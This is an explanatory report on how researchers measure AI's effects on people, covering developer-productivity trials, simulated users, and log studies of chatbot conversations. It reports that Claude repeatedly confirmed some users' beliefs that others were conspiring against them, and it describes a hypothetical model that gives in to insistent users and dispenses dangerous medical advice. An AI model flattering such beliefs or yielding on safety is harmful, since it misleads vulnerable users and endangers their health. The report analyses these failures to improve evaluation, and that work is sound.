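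The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for the developers' own predictions of difficulty, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34%.

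The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The slowdown result is now dated, because it comes from early-2025 tools and people who knew large, complex projects unusually well. But the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust cheaper studies that only ask people how much AI helps them.

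Developers rarely used AI on tasks where it was not allowed. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings of these tasks and found AI use in three, at least one of them apparently accidental. They allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Several developers also said that being in the study sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

The evidence on skill was very limited. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that person worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their earlier report and said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

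### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

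Reluctance to work without AI affected which developers joined the trial and which tasks they submitted for random assignment. Some developers refused to take part, including, METR believes, many who expected the most from AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

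Suppose ten tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The true average saving is 26%. If developers withhold two of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 20%, and if they withhold all four, it will be 10%. The remaining tasks are still assigned at random, so the trial is still internally valid, but its result no longer represents the developers' normal work. An informal reanalysis posted on an online forum fits this account. It estimated a 12% saving on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the sample.

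Further selection occurred after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This threatens internal validity because, if the unfinished tasks are the ones that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the real gain. That seems right for time saved, though a cut in pay to 50 dollars an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part. It is less clear for the value of the work, because developers with AI sometimes chose different tasks or produced work of different quality. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

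Each alternative METR is considering has drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments should improve compliance, but they cost more per hour and are less like everyday work. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but it would remove the real projects that made the first trial informative. METR could instead randomise whole developers, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. That would deter even more people who rely on AI, and it would reduce statistical power because each developer's work with AI could no longer be compared with their own work without it.

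Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. These are respondents' own estimates, and developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR still considers surveys a useful supplement to trials, partly because trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

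Researchers who study emotional dependence could run into the same selection problem. If they ask people to give up a companion app for a month, the most attached users will probably be the least willing to join.

### Ability today and ability after years of practice

An interviewee from an independent research institute distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they could use the same model after several years of practice. A trial with ordinary users addresses the first question, though readers often take one study to answer both. A developer deciding whether to release a model often needs an answer to the second, especially if it will publish the model's weights, which it cannot take back.

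Researchers can get closer to the second answer by recruiting expert users, training them for longer, switching off safety filters and providing better tools. They could also give the same model to a trained group and an untrained group to see how much the result depends on skill, but this would require more participants. None of these methods can reproduce years of practice by millions of people, who may find uses that no trainer thought of.

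Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their ability to work without it. This could also increase the gain measured in a later trial, because the control condition would have become harder for them. To separate this effect from other causes of a larger gain, researchers would need to track how well people perform without AI over the same years, while they can still recruit people willing to work without it.

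## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users are language models that play the human side of a conversation. Evaluators can use them to test a new model within hours of its release. They do not get better at the task with practice or refuse to work without AI, as human participants can. How much evaluators can learn about real users from simulated conversations depends on how closely these resemble real ones. Several teams have compared simulated and real conversations directly.

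### How a simulated-user test works

Researchers first give a language model a role, which usually includes a persona, a goal and some facts that the assistant being tested does not have. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimulatorArena* that if the assistant had these facts too, it could finish the task without talking to the user. For AnthroBench, the test of human-like behaviour, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 opening questions and had a model adapt each one to eight situations. A question about favourite childhood activities, for example, became part of a message from someone who felt burnt out.

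At each turn, the simulated user writes a message based on its role and the conversation so far, and the system under test replies without seeing the role. Luo and Gao (2026) explain in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* why replaying a real person's old messages, though simpler, fails. A fixed reply such as "yes" stops making sense once a new system asks a different question.

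Researchers also need a rule for when to end the conversation. AnthroBench ends every conversation after five turns. Other tests let the simulated user decide when to stop within limits, for example between the fourth and tenth turns. A short limit can hide harms that take longer to appear, and a simulated user that decides when to stop may continue long after a person would have given up.

Finally, a program grades the conversation. It may apply a fixed rule, such as checking whether the right refund appears in a database, or it may be another language model (a judge) that reads the transcript. AnthroBench uses three judges from different companies. Each judge checks every message three times for each of 13 behaviours, and the test counts a behaviour if at least two judges find it. This takes 561,600 ratings for each model tested, far more than human raters could provide.

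### The same medical trial with people and with simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with people and then repeated it with simulated patients. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

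Three groups each talked to a different model from 2024, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group provided 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
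| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at identifying the right level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their answers. The relevant condition was hard to pick out because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

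Scores on an exam-style benchmark did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios.

The simulated patients did not predict real people's performance either. GPT-4o played all of them, with instructions to use lay language, claim no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. They did better than real people at both naming relevant conditions and choosing a level of care. The scenarios in which they named relevant conditions more often were not the ones in which people did, and on the level of care, their results were only weakly related to people's. The simulated patient had the whole scenario in its instructions and was probably good at summarising it, so the simulation may have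 removed the difficulty of describing the scenario, where many people failed.

The simulated patients also varied too little. Each scenario ran ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The 300 simulated conversations therefore contained little more information on this measure than 30 would have.

This is strong evidence against one common type of simulator, but Bean and colleagues tested only one model with one prompt on ten scenarios. The human participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it better than someone reading about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

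### Customer service with real and simulated customers

Two other comparisons used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline or shop customers, normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, with three people attempting each of 165 tasks. They kept the agent the same and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

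The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. They gave all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people.

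Simulators were also too generous when they rated the agent afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic grading marked as failures, so even a perfect simulated customer would not have made the benchmark's grades match users' judgments.

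Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, ratings and outcomes into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while three separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The results were more encouraging for simulation on one component, the average gap in the agent's success rate across tasks of different difficulty. The groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, and GPT-4o, the closest simulator, differed from people by 9.6. A simulator can therefore produce fairly realistic success rates from unrealistic conversations. Greater general ability did not reliably help, since the newer GPT-5.1 differed from people by 17.2 points.

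Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with a simulated user understated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, for 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them.

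Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. The researchers sorted tasks by the agent's results in only five simulated runs. An agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably hard but solvable. People's results would then look less extreme than the simulator's even if the simulator imitated people perfectly. Sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing people's results with a separate set would avoid this.

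The artefact cannot easily explain the differences between groups, because every group faced the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries, the gap was largest for Indian participants and speakers of African American English, at 18.9 points each, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. With about 40 people in each group, small differences between these gaps could be due to chance.

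Overall averages can also hide errors. The researchers chose tasks evenly across the range of difficulty, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The simulator was off by nearly 12 points at a typical level of difficulty, but its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so its average almost exactly matched the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English.

The simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than the human ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent solely responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. Human users more often caused the failure themselves, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's execution and might neglect its ability to cope with confused customers.

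An agent's measured success rate can change when only the simulator changes. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Rewriting the simulator's instructions had mixed effects. Telling it to be less polite brought the results closer to those of speakers of African American English and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and city improved the match for India, but the same approach worsened the match for Kenya. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings lowered one simulator's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

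### More favourable results, and why they differ

*SimulatorArena* has the best results for simulated users. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine AI assistants, on maths tutoring and writing documents. The workers rated each assistant, and the researchers tested whether simulated conversations led to similar ratings. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A basic simulator reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the simulator had a detailed profile of a particular user, including their message length and how they gave feedback, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with 5 to 7 dollars for a human one.

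These correlations probably overstate how well the method would work with new users. A language model wrote each profile after reading the same conversation that the simulator then had to match, so the experiment mainly tests whether a simulator can imitate a user whose behaviour is already on record. The correlations also cover combinations of assistant and task, so they may partly reflect that some tasks are harder for everyone. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two weaker models, so much of the agreement may come from recognising those two.

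That matters when researchers use the simulator to compare good models. Dou and colleagues then tested 18 assistants, and 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for conversation quality in the writing task. A correlation of 0.70 across a much wider range of quality gives little reason to trust the ranking of models with such close scores.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what they measured. *SimulatorArena* tests whether a simulator ranks assistants correctly, while the τ-bench studies also test whether the success rates are accurate. A simulator that added 14 points to every assistant's score would still rank them perfectly. The tasks also differ, since a student can copy out a maths problem but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. Simulation is likely to do worse when the outcome depends on what information the user chooses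 to give.

The two τ-bench studies also used different agents, simulators, participants and tasks. Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues used 18, spread evenly by difficulty, which leaves more room for errors in both directions. Because of these differences, the studies do not settle whether simulators inflate success in general.

A simulator should match people's scores, but its conversations should also resemble real ones, which *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls content validity. The researchers had seven simulators attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects. They then compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features, including what users asked for, what feedback they gave and how much they revealed about themselves. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while simulators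 that relied on prompting averaged between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more personal information.

A simulator that works for ordinary chat may be useless for another purpose. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was the closest match to real users on most features in Liu and colleagues' comparison. But it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the best general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. This is probably because UserLM was trained on one of the two collections that supplied Liu and colleagues' real conversations, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions. Even in ordinary chat, UserLM did not reproduce the way real users' sadness varied by subject.

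### The case for simulation

Simulated users are more reliable for studying how a model behaves than for studying what a user achieves. AnthroBench, the best example, counts human-like behaviours, which does not depend on a simulated user making a good decision. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried different simulated users on some of the models, the order of the broad categories of behaviour stayed the same.

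In the trial with people, the version of Gemini that scored higher in simulation also seemed more human. The two methods are useful together because the trial shows that the behaviour being scored matters to people, and the simulation can measure that behaviour in every new model. Developers would not have to repeat the trial for each one, as long as models that scored higher still seemed more human to people.

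But the trial tested whether the behaviour matters, not whether the simulated users were realistic. A direct test of realism would count the 14 behaviours in participants' conversations and compare the totals with those from simulation. Ibrahim and colleagues did ask crowdworkers to rate 290 simulated dialogues for human-likeness, and the simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5, against 3.47 for the models under test. Its messages convinced readers, but that is easier than behaving as real users do. The simulated users in Liu and colleagues' study were more joyful and more open about themselves than real ones. If AnthroBench's simulated users were too, they may have drawn out more warmth than ordinary users would.

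The ethical argument for simulation is even stronger. Nobody should recruit a suicidal person to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse, or encourage someone's delusions to see how a model responds. A simulated user can play these roles without anyone getting hurt. If the model encourages self-harm in a plausible simulated conversation, the developer has found a fault worth fixing, however often it occurs in real use.

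A test that finds no failures is much less informative. Researchers find it hardest to compare simulations with the behaviour of the very people it would be wrong to put at risk. A simulator that misjudges shoppers by dialect could easily misjudge teenagers in distress. Clinicians can check whether simulated messages resemble what they hear from patients, and records of real conversations can help, but neither shows how often a vulnerable user would encounter a failure.

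### The right order but the wrong rate

A simulator can rank models correctly and still greatly underestimate how often they cause harm. Suppose that three models give dangerous medical advice only when the user leaves out an important symptom, and that real users leave it out in 40% of conversations but simulated users in 10%.

| Model | Dangerous advice when the symptom is missing | Rate with real users | Rate with simulated users |
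|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| B | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 2% |

The simulator ranks the models correctly but reports a quarter of the true rate. If the developer's limit for release is 3%, all three models pass in simulation, but B and C exceed the limit with real users.

Multiplying the simulated rates by four would correct them here, but the right multiplier depends on the users. For a group that leaves out the symptom 60% of the time, the multiplier would be six, and model C would give dangerous advice in 12% of conversations.

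Suppose a fourth model, D, always asks about missing symptoms but backs down when a user insists that nothing is seriously wrong. Real users insist in 20% of conversations, and D gives dangerous advice in 30% of those, for an overall rate of 6%. The simulated users are too agreeable to insist, so D's simulated rate is zero. D looks like the safest of the four models in simulation, although A and B are safer with real users. The simulator's perfect record on the first three models did not show that it could assess a model that fails in a different way.

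Errors in automated grading come on top of this. Luo and Gao give the standard formula for a judge that makes mistakes:

expected measured rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true rate

Suppose a judge catches 80% of dangerous conversations but also flags 5% of safe ones. With real users, model A's true rate of 2% would appear as 6.5%, and model C's 8% as 11%. C is four times as dangerous as A but would look less than twice as dangerous. Researchers can recover the true rates if people have checked enough of the judge's decisions. This corrects the judge's errors, but not the errors caused by a simulated user who never leaves out a symptom.

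### What validation should require

A developer that uses simulation to choose between two models needs evidence that the simulation ranks models correctly, including models of similar quality. A developer that claims a harm occurs in fewer than 3% of conversations needs evidence that the simulation estimates absolute rates accurately. A developer deciding what to fix needs evidence that simulated conversations fail for the same reasons as real ones. Most safety decisions involve all three, so validation should test each separately rather than rely on a single correlation or index.

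When the goal is to rank models, people and simulated users should test the same models on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full comparison in simulation and having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every subject area. Researchers would then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. This is a sensible compromise, and it would also work when simulation is used as a first screen before human studies.

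Researchers who use simulated users to estimate absolute rates should decide in advance how large an error they can accept. For a rare harm with a true rate of 2%, estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 human conversations for each model and group of users. A fair comparison also needs a second group of people to show how closely two human samples match, since a simulator should not have to match people more closely than that.

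To compare types of failure, reviewers should classify failed conversations without knowing whether the user was a person or a simulation. They should look especially for failures that appear only with people, like model D's, because more simulation would not reveal them.

Researchers should report each of these results separately for every group of users they make claims about. If they have tested a simulator only against American adults, they can claim only that it works for American adults. They should also test it on conversations they did not use to build or adjust it. Otherwise, they will learn only how well it copies people whose conversations they had already used.

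Validation also has to be repeated as systems and users change. Before any evaluation, Luo and Gao recommend checking that the simulated user sticks to its goal and persona, writes understandable messages and behaves consistently from run to run. They re-estimate the judge's error rates whenever the product, its users, the judge's instructions or the underlying model changes. The comparison with people also needs repeating, because a new model under test may fail in new ways and a new simulator may behave differently under the same instructions. Developers can keep an old simulator to make scores comparable over time, but it won't reflect later changes in how real users behave.

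## Can records of real conversations replace experiments?

Simulated users only approximate what people do, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has records of millions of real conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues call the study of such records retrospective evaluation. Researchers draw a sample of conversations, and a language model labels each one for signs of a behaviour or harm, such as a user saying they can't cope without the chatbot. To protect privacy, researchers usually see only the labels, or summaries of many similar conversations. They then compare the labels across topics, users and dates. To learn how the conversations relate to the rest of users' lives, they have to link the labels to outside data, usually from a survey.

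### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly published a log study and a randomised trial of ChatGPT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 25 classifiers for the log study. Each is a prompt containing a narrow question about a conversation, which a language model answers. Five classifiers detect broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 detect specific signs, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, and run only if a related theme is present.

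The team ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared very heavy users of the feature with randomly chosen ones. It also collected 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey.

Among the roughly 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were mainly in English, most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs. But among the top tenth of users for each sign, a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these people. Users who described ChatGPT as a friend in the survey showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations for this comparison.

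The researchers also followed heavy users over time. The signs became less common or stayed level for most of them, but became more common for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT caused the increase, because OpenAI did not know what else was happening in those users' lives.

### What the four-week trial added

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic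 (excessive or compulsive) use.

The trial's clearest advantage over the logs was in studying the effect of voice. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. But when the trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs, and text users showed the most overall. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The difference in the logs is therefore poor evidence that voice makes people more emotional. The trial doesn't rule out such an effect on people who choose voice, since nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

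After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The largest coefficient was 0.11, for dependence, which participants reported on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with heavier use. Although participants were randomly assigned, adjusting for time spent can bias the comparison because the treatment itself changed that time. Participants with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The loss of three in five recruits may also have left different kinds of people in each group.

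Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and reported more dependence, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so this result is a correlation, like those in the logs, even though it comes from a randomised trial. A trial that randomly assigned different daily limits would provide better evidence of whether longer use causes these outcomes.

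The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group as well as among chatbot users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to use Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI.

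### Why heavy users can look lonelier

Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are lonely, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Half of the lonely users use it heavily, compared with a tenth of the others.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 56% | 12% |

Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely as other users, although the chatbot has had no effect on loneliness. Suppose instead that it helps, and that 20 of the 100 lonely heavy users stop being lonely. The share of heavy users who are lonely falls only to 44%, so a researcher who surveyed everyone once could still conclude that a helpful chatbot was harmful. The same pattern could appear if the chatbot made people lonely. A larger sample would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show what caused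 it.

Surveying people twice helps because researchers can see who changed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this and links sustained chatbot companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Among people who kept using chatbots, it found no direct link between initial intensity of use and later well-being (estimate 0.00, interval −0.11 to 0.11). The indirect path is plausible, but knowing which change came first does not show that it caused the other. Someone who moves to a new city may start relying on a chatbot and then see less of their friends because of the move.

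Changes over time can also mislead. In the ChatGPT trial, people who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, although heavier users, who had also tended to socialise less at the start, generally came to socialise even less. Phang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may be regression to the mean. People who answer a survey in an unusually bad week will probably give more typical answers next time, whatever they do in between. If people turn to a chatbot when they feel worst, before-and-after surveys will tend to make it look helpful even if it has no effect.

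### Anthropic's search for rare harms

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgments or taking over personal decisions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the analysis in January 2026.

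A small model first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model rated these from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment and on four factors that might make it more likely, including emotional attachment and vulnerability. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised them. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

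The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs:

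100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

The ChatGPT trial produced 31,857 conversations. At the same rate, about 24 of them would be this severe, or fewer than three in each of the nine groups, which is far too few to compare the groups. But 76,000 conversations could come from far fewer people, since a few heavy users could account for many of them.

Most of these ratings measure potential harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user became more dependent over several months.

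A second analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause could be a change in the models, the users or who chose to leave ratings. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. Developers who treat user approval as a measure of benefit could therefore reward the behaviour they want to reduce.

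### When the classifier makes mistakes

The large sample makes Anthropic's figures look more precise than they are. The interval for actual distortion of beliefs runs only from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts for chance variation in the sample, not the classifier's mistakes.

When a harm is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort estimates of how often it occurs. Anthropic's 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of the 110,233 that passed the first screen. If the larger model wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe, errors could account for nearly the whole figure. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations. Across all seven scales, the ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Even perfect agreement on 50 conversations would be compatible with an error rate of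 almost 6%, so this check cannot establish how many of the severe cases are real.

Other errors make the figures too low. In a separate test, the first screen removed about 12% of the conversations that the full set of classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise count. The estimate would improve most if people checked, with users' consent, random samples of the conversations rated severe and of those rated harmless.

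Role-play makes records of real conversations harder to interpret. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an outside audit of AI companions, excluded conversations in which the user was writing fiction or playing a character, because the character's distress was not the user's. Anthropic's classifier for detecting users who treat Claude as an authority also flagged role-play in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. A researcher who read the conversation might recognise the role-play at once, but privacy rules often prevent researchers from reading it.

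### Who can study the logs

Both companies studied their own products with their own models. Not all of their findings were flattering, but outsiders cannot check the conversations or choose different questions. Public collections such as WildChat and ShareGPT are a poor substitute, because people are unlikely to agree to publish conversations about suicide or an affair.

Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs. Conversations contain medical details and information about other people, and removing names does not always make them anonymous. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes that many users wrongly believe that laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protect what they tell a chatbot. This misunderstanding is a reason to share data carefully, but it also weakens any claim that users knowingly agreed to let the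 company analyze their conversations. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, including how customers use a product and how its safeguards work. That risk justifies withholding raw conversations, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold overall rates of harm.

A secure research environment would let approved outside researchers analyse conversations on protected computers and take away only results that had been checked for private information. They could then correct bad classifiers and investigate unexpected patterns. The main drawback is that they would still see sensitive conversations, so they would need strict rules and ethics review.

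Aggregate queries would let outsiders send a question to the company and receive only totals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their classifier prompts, so a regulator could ask several companies to run the same prompts, then compare the rates. An auditor would need to check that each company used a fair sample and the same classifying model. Systems that hide small totals to protect privacy could also hide the rare harms that logs are valuable for finding.

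Users can also donate their own conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used donations from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, another companion service. Of these, 167 agreed to share data, but 37 provided only fragments, which left 155 transcripts from 130 people. The researchers ran the analysis on local models so that no conversations went to an outside company. Donation gives researchers clear consent and lets them link transcripts to survey answers, but they cannot tell from 130 volunteers how common a problem is among millions of users.

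### Access under European law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law on online services, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It now applies, at least in part, to ChatGPT, which the European Commission classed as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status. Its search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

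OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the new duties, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Researchers will then be able to apply for data through a national regulator, and OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

It is less clear which conversations researchers will be able to study. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. The risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, which gives researchers an argument for wider access. But ChatGPT may never search the web during a conversation about loneliness, and OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover such a conversation. Companion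 apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU do not have to give researchers this access, even if their users become dependent on them.

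## What should a standard protocol fix, and what should it leave open?

Trials, simulated conversations and company records are used to answer different questions, so their results don't have to match. But two trials of the same harm can be just as hard to compare, because each team chooses its own definitions, tasks and measures. A standard protocol would fix some of those choices for every team.

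Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares four uses. RAND applies the word to any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for weapons risks but does not define how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to improvements from one version of a model to the next rather than to people's performance. If a regulator reads that several models provide "little uplift", the phrase could mean something different for each model.

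Companies' reports on new models, often called system cards, can also leave out basic facts. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed could not tell from such reports whether participants had taken a multiple-choice exam or planned a complex project, or how long they had: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Tests with the same name can also differ. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. This was meant to make the test harder and more realistic, but scores on the two versions are not comparable.

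Research on emotional harm has the same problem. The month-long companionship trial measured sadness at the end of conversations, while the ChatGPT trial measured emotional dependence. Both concern attachment, but nobody can average the two results or say which system had the larger effect.

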